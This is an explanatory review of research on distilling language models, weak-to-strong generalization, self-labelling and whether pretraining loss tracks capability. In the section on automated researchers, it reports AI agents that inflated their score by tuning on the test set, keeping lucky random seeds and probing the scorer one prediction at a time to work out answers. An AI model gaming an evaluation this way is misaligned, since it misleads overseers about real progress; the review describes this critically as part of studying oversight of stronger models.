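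Without several safeguards, small students quickly fell into the likelihood trap, learning to write short, repetitive or meaningless strings to which the teacher assigned high probability. Gu and colleagues corrected for length and mixed the teacher's probabilities into the student's, with a 20% weight, while the student wrote. For a 125-million-parameter student, leaving out the length correction reduced overlap with reference answers from 24.6 to 14.7 on a 100-point scale.

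*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) compared several divergences, using students with 77 million to 800 million parameters and a teacher with about 3 billion. Relative to the usual methods, on-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic.

No divergence was best for everything. Reverse KL did much better than forward KL when the students learned to follow general instructions, but forward KL also did well in arithmetic. In summarisation, mode-seeking divergences helped most when the student sampled at a temperature of 1, and the choice of divergence hardly mattered when the student always took the most likely token. Training with reverse KL evidently has some of the same effect as sampling at a low temperature.

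### On-policy distillation in large models

Reverse KL has since become the default for on-policy distillation, according to *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains why on-policy distillation is attractive for reasoning. In reinforcement learning with a checker, only the whole solution is graded, so it takes many attempts to identify which step was wrong. A teacher's probabilities provide feedback on each token.

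The article reproduces figures from the developers of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models. They first trained a student model on a teacher's answers. Further training then gave these results on the 2024 AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions.

| Further training | GPU hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6% | 61.3% |
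| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 63.3% |

The saving depends on already having a strong teacher, and these hours presumably exclude the teacher's own training. Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, in which on-policy distillation raised the model's AIME score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. The lab estimated that training on more of a teacher's written answers would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computation for the same gain.

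In one example from the article, the student was asked how many whole ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The feedback from the teacher's probabilities heavily penalised the words that began the mistaken approach, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the earlier text. Checking only the final answer would have shown that it was wrong, but not where the mistake began.

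Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable", in the sense that low reverse KL always means behaviour that is probable under the teacher. Such behaviour can still be bad. MiniLLM's students produced repetitive strings that were also probable under their teacher. If the teacher is wrong, its probabilities will reward the same error in the student.

On-policy distillation also cannot teach an answer that the student never writes, so the lab first trains the student on written examples. This training minimises forward KL and makes new outputs possible. Minimising reverse KL then selects among them.

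### Distilling the likeliest answers

The power samplers described earlier find a model's more probable solutions, but they must generate many candidates for each question. In October 2026, in *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues trained a model to write such solutions at the first attempt, without telling it which answers were right. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student. The student wrote 16 candidates for each training question, and the teacher's probabilities, raised to the power of 4, determined how strongly the training reinforced each one.

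On 250 problems from MATH500, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8% with one answer and 79.2% when the sampler used 16 candidates, a gain of 12.4 points. The trained student scored 78.4% with one answer, so it kept 11.6 of those points. Running the sampler on the trained student added only 1.6 points, which suggests that training had already provided most of the sampler's benefit.

Here the most common kind of answer was usually correct. That will not hold for every model and subject. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also easy to improve, since other researchers have done so even with rewards unrelated to correctness. But Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues got similar gains from other base models. For example, Qwen3-8B-Base's score rose from 65.5% to 78.3% at a temperature of 1.

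Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, lost 4.75 points when the researchers trained it the same way. It gained 3.25 points when they added a forward-KL term that kept it from concentrating on too few answers. Before this training, lowering its temperature had raised its score by only 0.6 points, compared with 19.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so there was much less to gain from making its likely answers even more likely.

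### Style without ability

A student model can copy a teacher's writing style without acquiring its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT answers that people had posted online. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

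Factual tests gave a different picture. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Imitation data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations with ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

The broad data also failed to improve the students on tests of general knowledge and programming, and adding more of it made little difference. Starting from a larger base model helped much more.

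The students' style moved steadily closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the model also used a list 13% of the time before training on ChatGPT's answers, and 81% of the time after training on the most data. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another, a student produced an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but nearly everything in its answer was false.

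The training objective makes this result unsurprising. Every answer in the data shows ChatGPT's style, but a given fact may appear once or not at all, so a student can lower its loss a good deal by learning the style alone. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly helps a model express what it learned in pretraining, and that examples with facts it never learned may teach it to guess.

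The figures for Natural Questions probably overstate both the harm and the benefit. The test requires an exact match with a short answer, so a student that has learned to write conversational paragraphs could lose points even when its response contains the right fact. The student also learned the expected format from the targeted data, about 6,000 brief questions and answers. But format doesn't explain why crowdworkers approved of wrong answers. They mostly lacked the expertise or time to check them, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same pattern.

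### What reasoning traces changed

Later students learned from reasoning traces, in which the teacher writes out its working before giving an answer. Qwen3-8B-Base reached 60% on the 2024 AIME after training on 400,000 prompts with traces from QwQ-32B, another Qwen model. Thinking Machines Lab also cites scores of 55.5% and 69.7% for 7- and 14-billion-parameter students trained on 800,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces. A later 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek student scored 86%. Each AIME problem has one numerical answer, so an authoritative tone can't raise a student's score.

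Imitation had therefore produced real ability, at least in mathematics, probably because the style of a reasoning trace is part of the skill. A student that learns to try a case, check the result and start again will solve more problems, whereas it does not learn a fact by copying the layout of a factual answer. The trace also shows the intermediate steps, each of which is easier to learn than going straight from question to answer.

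The later students also had better base models and far more data, and they were learning a single subject. Gudibande and colleagues had already found in 2023 that narrow imitation worked, so the new results partly support their findings. Each further gain took more data. AIME scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, and Thinking Machines Lab estimated that going from 60% to 70% would take about two million prompts.

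### What happens to variety

Zucchet and Linderman found that the loss of variety in on-policy distillation comes from reverse KL, not from training on the student's own text. They trained a small Qwen3 model with forward KL and with reverse KL, both on its own answers and on its teacher's. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for all three teachers. Training on the student's own answers raised entropy slightly, an effect a third to a half as large as that of the choice of divergence. Each result comes from a single training run, but the pattern was consistent.

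Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that summaries became less varied as training moved from forward to reverse KL. In MiniLLM, Gu and colleagues found that 99.0% of the four-word sequences in the student's responses were distinct, compared with 99.3% for the teacher. This doesn't necessarily contradict Agarwal and colleagues' result, because it measures only whether wording repeats, and a student could use fresh wording throughout and still give everyone the same kind of answer. Gu and colleagues did not measure variety across several responses to one prompt, and argued that for many uses one correct response is enough.

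In *Sharpen Without Search*, the student's attempts became more alike, but the student also solved more problems. At a temperature of 1, the share of problems it solved within four attempts rose from 82.0% to 88.5%, while its accuracy on a single attempt rose more, from 50.3% to 73.3%. Four attempts are too few to show whether the student had lost its rarest solutions, because in the studies of reinforcement learning, base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to overtake their trained versions.

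The losses can build up when a model teaches itself repeatedly. In another of Zucchet and Linderman's experiments, the teacher was the student with feedback on the task added to its prompt. The student wrote answers without the feedback, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. Reverse KL made the student less varied, which made the next teacher less varied, until entropy collapsed. Using a divergence partway between forward and reverse KL prevented the collapse, as long as the teacher changed more slowly than the student.

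### Students that beat their teachers

Some students outperform their teachers, even when they are smaller. One of MiniLLM's students, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored 58.5 on the SelfInst requests, while its 13-billion-parameter teacher scored 56.1. The student was also slightly ahead on the other two sets that GPT-4 scored. Gu and colleagues suspect that it benefited from training on text it had generated, which its teacher had never done. In *Sharpen Without Search*, the student scored 78.5% on MATH500, while the frozen copy that taught it scored 70.1% at the same low temperature. A model can beat its teacher by producing the teacher's good answers more reliably, so neither student needed a better source of answers.

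A student with several teachers can also become better overall than any of them. Some developers train a specialist for each field and score the student's answers with whichever specialist fits the question. A student that matched each specialist in its own field would outscore all of them on a test covering all their fields.

Adding a reward to distillation lets a student favour answers that its teacher seldom gives. Agarwal and colleagues combined distillation with a reward for summaries consistent with the original article. The student's summaries were more consistent than those of a teacher 12 times its size. Giving distillation more weight made the summaries more like the human-written references but reduced the gain in consistency.

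A newer method obtains a reward from the teacher itself. Let p₀ be the student before distillation. If the teacher is a version of that same model after reinforcement learning, the ratio p / p₀ shows which answers the training made more likely. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) gives the score for each token as

λ × log(p / p₀) − log(π / p₀)

The student that maximizes this score assigns probabilities proportional to p₀ × (p / p₀)^λ. When λ is 1, p₀ cancels out and the method becomes ordinary on-policy distillation. When λ is above 1, the student moves past the teacher in the direction the teacher moved from p₀.

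Suppose reinforcement learning raised the teacher's share of excellent answers from 10% to 30%, cut its share of wrong answers from 30% to 10% and left mediocre ones at 60%. At λ = 1.25, the student would do better than the teacher, with 37% excellent answers and 7% wrong ones. Mediocre answers would still be the most common, but the ratio would not raise their share, because the teacher's training did not make them any more likely.

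*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) tested this with 4-billion-parameter students and teachers of the same size that had been trained with reinforcement learning in mathematics or programming. With λ at 1.25, the students outperformed both their teachers and students trained by ordinary on-policy distillation in every setting. Raising λ to 1.5 sometimes made training unstable and the students worse. The ratio also includes any unwanted behavior the teacher learned from its rewards, and a higher λ would exaggerate that too.

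## Does a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels copy the errors or the intent?

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels usually copies some of the errors in them but still outperforms the weaker model. It copies the most errors when they follow a pattern that is easy to learn. Letting the strong model rely partly on its own predictions reduces the copying, but only if it has already learned the concept the labels are meant to teach.

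### Labels from a weaker judge

Distillation normally starts with a teacher worth copying, but if the supervisor is worse than the student could be, copying it perfectly is a failure. The student trains on the supervisor's labels and never sees the answer key. Where the two differ, the student's answers show whether it has learned the supervisor's mistakes or the task itself. The small supervisor model stands in for the people whose text a base model imitates, so its labels correspond to likely human text and the answer key to good answers.

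Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) set up this test at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They expected that people would one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small models to stand in for those people. Their base models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. For each task, they did the following:

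1. They fine-tuned a small model on correctly labelled examples. This was the supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled a second set of examples that it had not seen.
3. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score was the ceiling.
5. They scored all three models against the correct answers to new questions.

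Their main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the PGR is 15 / 30, or 0.5. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that learns as much from weak labels as from correct ones has a PGR of 1.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

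The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors. Larger students recovered more, and the largest often recovered over 50%.

In chess, the models had to find the best first move in a puzzle. Students recovered more than 40% of the gap when they were not much larger than their supervisors, but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. Some ended up worse than the base model without fine-tuning. The base models had learned from games by players rated 1800 or higher, so a much weaker player's moves may have taught them to play below their ability, much as Maia-2 does when given a low rating. Results improved when a small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next. The same approach helped only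 a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

For reward modelling, the models predicted which of two ChatGPT responses a person had preferred. Students recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is the least encouraging result, because training a model beyond human ability would require a reward model better than its human labellers. The share recovered rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which responses people had preferred.

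Burns and colleagues also changed the training target so that the student could overrule its supervisor. They called the addition an auxiliary confidence loss. For a yes-or-no question, the new target is

(1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%. The student's answer rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the highest value they used, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. Training therefore makes the student slightly more confident in its answer, whereas ordinary training would have pulled its estimate towards 0.3.

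The confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. It slightly worsened the results of small students. The loss is a kind of sharpening, so it should help only when the student's most likely answers are usually right.

### How much the students copied

A student that fitted unlimited weak labels perfectly would only match its supervisor, giving a PGR of 0, so it can do better only by fitting the labels imperfectly. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised PGR by about 15 points on language tasks and about 5 in reward modelling, compared with training to the end, but finding the peak requires ground-truth labels.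 The confidence loss greatly reduced the drop in accuracy on language tasks.

The researchers also measured how often students agreed with their supervisors. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A student that answered every question correctly would agree with it on exactly those 70. A student that agrees on 67 of the 70 and copies 18 of the 30 errors agrees on 85 questions. It still gets 79 right, because it also correctly answers the 12 questions where it didn't copy the supervisor's error. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some errors even when they outperformed the supervisors.

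Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. But in *TruthfulQA*, larger models repeated human misconceptions more often. A likely reason is that these misconceptions appear throughout the pretraining text, while little in that text would have taught GPT-4 what mistakes a small model makes.

Simple classifiers trained on the students' internal activity were also clearly more accurate than the students' own answers. The researchers trained these classifiers with correct labels on a selection of the language tasks. The classifiers averaged 72% accuracy on the base model and 78% after it had been trained on weak labels, so the weak labels had made the right answer easier to find in the model's internal activity. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

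The kind of error mattered as much as the number. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes. Random mistakes did little harm, because they cancel out with enough examples. When all the mistakes were on the longest questions, the student quickly learned the pattern. In a more extreme test, they added a sentence to each question stating the supervisor's verdict, so the student could copy it from the text. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

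Training only on questions the supervisor can answer might avoid its errors. The researchers tried this in chess by training models on correct solutions to easy puzzles. The models improved on the test set overall, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did about as well as without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. In a separate experiment, keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident in helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

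### When disagreement means improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it. Their result concerns numerical scores. If d is the average squared difference between two sets of scores, then

d(student, truth) ≤ d(supervisor, truth) − d(student, supervisor)

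The last term is the misfit, the disagreement that remains after the student has fitted the supervisor's labels as closely as it can.

Suppose a supervisor scores two essays 7 and 5, while both deserve a 4. The student's internal representation treats the essays as equivalent, so it has to give them the same score, and its best fit to the labels is 6 for both. The supervisor's average squared error is (3² + 1²) / 2, or 5. The student's is 4, a gain of 1, which equals the misfit between its scores and the supervisor's. The student has removed the supervisor's inconsistency, but it still scores both essays two points too high. A student of this kind copies every error that its representation can express, and if the representation can express them all, both the misfit and the gain are zero.

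The proof assumes that the student finds the best possible fit to the supervisor's labels across all possible inputs, and that the true scores are among those it could learn to give. It also assumes that the set of functions the student can learn is convex, so the average of any two of them is also in the set. The set is convex when developers train only the model's last linear layer.

The assumption about the true scores matters most in practice. If the two essays really deserved 7 and 5, the supervisor's scores would be correct, and the student's disagreement would be all error. Disagreement is therefore a sign of improvement only if one already trusts the student's representation. Charikar and colleagues show that the result still holds under small violations of the assumption, with extra error terms that shrink as the representation improves and the number of labels grows. In their experiments,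 the gain closely matched the misfit.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives lower and upper bounds on the student's error and identifies two main constraints, the supervisor's quality and the training objective. A student cannot be much better than its supervisor without disagreeing with it, but training on the supervisor's labels tends to reduce that disagreement. The paper therefore advises against training the student for too long, which is consistent with the decline that Burns and colleagues saw.

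Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to a wide family of error measures that includes KL divergence. This makes it apply to classification, where models give probabilities:

KL(truth ‖ student) ≤ KL(truth ‖ supervisor) − KL(student ‖ supervisor)

The guarantee requires the student to minimise the last term, which is reverse KL, whereas ordinary training minimises forward KL. It also requires a convex set of functions, which a single classification layer does not provide. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore had the student average the outputs of many such layers, about 100 in some experiments, and proved that the remaining error approaches zero as the number of layers grows.

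### Reverse KL with weak labels

Suppose two questions look the same to the student, and the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 on one and 0.30 on the other. A student trained to minimise forward KL gives "yes" the ordinary average, 0.645, on both. Minimising reverse KL averages the log-odds instead, which gives 0.87, closer to the label the supervisor was more confident about. This mode-seeking behaviour narrows a distilled student's answers, but it could be useful when the supervisor is unreliable, because a weak model's confident labels are usually its better ones.

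Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) made this argument and tested it in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. They used GPT-2 models to judge which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless, with 4,000 weakly labelled examples for each task. Students trained with reverse KL were more accurate than those trained with forward KL in all 12 combinations of task, supervisor and student, and models from another family showed a similar trend. In 10 of the 12, students trained with reverse KL or the closely related reverse cross-entropy at least matched their supervisors. They fell short in the other two, so the assumptions behind the theoretical guarantee evidently did not hold in those cases.

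These were small models choosing between two options. Reverse KL is favored partly because it ignores a weak supervisor's unreliable ranking of the many less likely options, but a choice between two options has no such ranking. Yao and colleagues also warn that reverse KL may amplify a supervisor's biases. If the confident "yes" in the example above were wrong, reverse KL would move the student further from the truth than forward KL would.

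### Labels that predict one another

If the student knows more than its supervisor, perhaps it can do without one. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had base models label their own training data. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels in which the model could predict each label from all the others. The score for this mutual predictability is

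sum over all examples i of log p(label i | example i, all other labelled examples)

Suppose there are 100 claims to label as true or false. If the labels follow a concept that the model understands, the model might predict each label from the others with a probability of 0.9, for a score of 100 × ln 0.9, or −10.5. If they follow a rule that the model barely recognizes, the probability might be 0.6 and the score −51. Labeling every claim true could score even better, at about −1, because the pattern is easy to continue. The method rules this out with simple consistency checks, such as not allowing two different answers to the same problem to both be labeled true.

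There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method searches step by step. It starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. If the score improves, it keeps the change. If the score falls, it sometimes still keeps the change, but less often as the search continues. Starting with eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately, because the search could correct them later.

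The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on the resulting labels. The table gives accuracy on new examples.

| Task | Model's own labels | Correct labels | Labels from individual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% | Not tested |
| Is this answer to a *TruthfulQA* question true? | 90.9% | 92.0% | Not tested |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | Not tested | 65.5% |

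In a fourth task, the model had to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right about 60% of the time, while the model was right 79.7% of the time with its own labels and 80.5% with correct ones. When the researchers instead asked base models about one example at a time, the models often did no better than guessing on the three tasks in the table.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) groups this method with Karan and Du's power sampler because both search for outputs that are jointly probable under the pretrained model. On these tasks, the labels that were most plausible as a set were also mostly correct, even though the model could not reliably label examples one at a time.

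Self-labelling recovers the intent of a task only if the intended concept is salient to the model, meaning that the model would naturally use it when given the task description. Wen, Ankner and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The model matched this person's preferences no better than chance, because the sun has little to do with what it understands by a good poem. A few labels from the person might have conveyed the rule.

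They also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The base model labelled 5,000 pairs of responses. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It scored higher in chat and safety but lower in mathematics and programming. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they could partly reflect biases that the models share.

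### Automated researchers

The largest reported improvement of 2026 came from AI agents that designed the training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 a weak supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The task was again to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

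Several of the agents' methods use the student's predictions to decide how far to trust each label. One method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on each kind of example, combines the label with the student's prediction by Bayes' rule, trains the student on the result and then repeats the process. Suppose the student gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. The probability that A is better falls to 73% if the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such examples, and to 31% if it is right 90% of the time. Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, discards the half of the labels that fit worst with the student's internal representation.

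The 0.97 figure probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which in effect let them tune their methods on the test set. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The comparison with human researchers is also uneven, because the researchers tuned existing methods for a week, while the agents had far more working hours and could invent new methods.

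Tests on new data are more informative. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the student's judgment was much weaker. When the researchers tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, within the margin of error. They attribute this to the base model's weak preferences between the responses, and suspect that asking it to reason before choosing would have drawn out more of its knowledge.

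### Would it work with people as supervisors?

One objection Burns and colleagues raised to their own experiment is that the right answers may have been unusually easy to elicit from the student, because its pretraining text already contained people's answers to similar questions, at the level of the answer key. On many language tasks, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to elicit from a model.

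In reply, they ran a test with image models that had learned from pictures without labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and a stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, so they recovered 58% and 42% of the gap between AlexNet and their ceilings. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor without having seen labelled examples in pretraining. But people are good at naming the object in a photograph, so the test provides little evidence about knowledge beyond theirs. The blog-post experiment comes closer to testing that, because the model clearly outperformed people, although it only had to detect statistical patterns in writing.

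The other objection is that human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's, because a base model has already learned to predict them. If people label its training data, "what a person would say" may be the simplest rule that fits the labels. The added verdicts simulated this by making the supervisor trivial to copy, and almost all of the gain disappeared. Similarly, Krestnikov's small models favored the truth over random errors, but not over a consistent false rule.

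The replies are only partial. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks when copying the supervisor was trivial, but the average gain was tiny. Training on the model's own labels avoids the labellers' errors, and the *TruthfulQA* result suggests that a model can tell truth from popular misconception when it labels many answers together. But those misconceptions are well documented, and Llama may have seen the test's questions and answers in pretraining. Wen, Ankner and colleagues could not check this, though they point out that the data for their Claude assistant was certainly not in its pretraining text. If nearly everyone is wrong about something and no one has written a correction, labels that follow the misconception could predict one another as well as true labels do.

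Some of these tests could not have detected a student that was better than people. In the comparison of replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, the answer key was a majority vote of four people. A student that outperformed one annotator had become better at predicting what several people would say, so the test was still measuring plausibility. If the student had noticed a flaw that all four missed, its answer would have counted as a mistake.

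## Have better text prediction and better answers risen together?

Language models have become better at both predicting text and answering questions, but the two abilities have not improved at the same rate. OpenAI's models gave far better answers in late 2025 than in 2023, although their pretraining loss had hardly changed. In 2026 the loss fell quickly, without a matching jump in broad measures of capability. Small models also predicted text better than people do, but were much worse at answering questions.

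### People and models at the same task

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) gave 60 people the task that models are trained on in pretraining. Participants read random passages of web text, guessing each token before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters did better than every participant.

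A single guess ignores the rest of the probability distribution, which pretraining also scores. Nobody can state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so a second experiment asked for ratios. Participants read the start of a passage and saw two candidates for the next token. One was the real next token, and the other came from GPT-2. They chose one of 11 values, from 1% to 99%, for how likely each was to be right. If h(x) is the probability a person gives to token x, then for the real token y

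h(y) = 1 / [sum over all tokens x of h(x) / h(y)]

Suppose a reader thinks y has two serious alternatives, the first half as likely as y and the second a quarter as likely. The reader's probability for y is then 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. The researchers estimated the sum in the denominator from about ten alternatives generated by GPT-2 per passage, correcting for how often GPT-2 would generate each one. By this estimate, people predicted the text worse than the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 117 million parameters.

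The second result is less secure than the first. It rests on 120 passages, and some participants found the scoring hard to understand. The scoring heavily penalises anyone who says 99% and is wrong, so the estimate partly measures how badly people put numbers on their beliefs. The method also errs in people's favour, because with so few suggestions it underestimates the loss of any predictor very unlike GPT-2.

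One objection to both experiments is that people read words, not tokens, so the task was unfamiliar. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably. But that filter also removed many rare names, which models are good at predicting, so it isn't clear how much of the narrowing came from removing unfamiliar tokens. Practice made little difference. Seven participants each made more than 500 guesses, over about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. But five hours is not much practice, and readers may anticipate words in ways they can't report on request, so the experiments show how well people can play this game rather than everything they know about text.

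The paper assumes that models of the time answered questions worse than people did. On the *TruthfulQA* questions, which researchers chose to draw false answers from such models, the largest GPT-3 gave true and informative answers about a quarter as often as a person did, though it was nearly twice as good as people at guessing tokens.

Shlegeris and colleagues attribute the difference to what each task requires. A predictor has to spread its probability over everything that might plausibly follow, while a writer needs only one good continuation. Knowing how common various surnames are lowers a model's loss whenever a name comes up, but it rarely improves an answer. Better prediction and better answers could still be closely linked across models, since all of them learn in roughly the same way.

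### The case for pretraining loss

Pachocki argues that better text prediction and better answers are linked, because he thinks later training mostly draws on intelligence that pretraining has produced. He published OpenAI's loss curve to support a proposal that AI companies agree on capability limits until they can monitor their models better.

The curve shows the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists its main values, and *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) describes the abilities that Pachocki links to those values.

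| Log-perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective reasoning in written steps, which led to OpenAI's reasoning models |
| Below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |

These numbers look close together because they are averages per token. A drop from 0.99 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token passage about ten billion (e²³) times more probable.

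A small fall in loss may also matter more than it seems, because part of the loss is entropy that no model can remove. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would remove nearly half of the avoidable loss if that entropy were 0.6, but less than a quarter if it were 0.3. Nobody knows its actual value. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges, along with the measure's distance from practical tests of ability.

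The table can't show that lower loss caused the new abilities, since post-training improved over the same years. It also matches abilities to values after the fact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is fascinated by how well loss still correlates with perceived performance, but notes that loss measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks.

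### How good is the measurement?

OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own internal code, which it kept out of training. Private code is a better test than web pages, because a model may have memorised web pages during training, which lowers its loss without improving its predictions. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. In *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among the people who built that model, one of them calls the internal codebase their best held-out text and mentions a joke that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

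The curve is a narrow measure of plausibility because it records how well a model predicts code from programmers at one company, not people's writing in general. If AI tools wrote some of that code, the curve also partly measures how well a model predicts AI output. Newer models also train on more code, so they might have improved more at code than at other text. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this last point soon after the curve appeared.

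Mowshowitz also reports a worry that the curve may not account for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a model assigns a 1,000-token file a log-likelihood of −900 nats, the loss is 0.90 nats per token. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 950 tokens and the log-likelihood stays the same, the loss rises to 0.947. Dividing by the number of characters or bytes instead would avoid the problem.

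OpenAI admits that the sample is also small. Ord suspected that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it. Without the code, independent researchers can't repeat the measurement, and nobody can directly compare OpenAI's values with Anthropic's, which come from Anthropic's code.

### Equal loss, unequal answers

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The objection is that loss misses what happens after that stage. Kaplan compares it with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index uses a statistical model that gives each AI system an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the results. Anthropic's version adds many benchmarks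 of its own, so according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organisation behind the index, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models as follows, and The Rupture Brief has the same values for the first two.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
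| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

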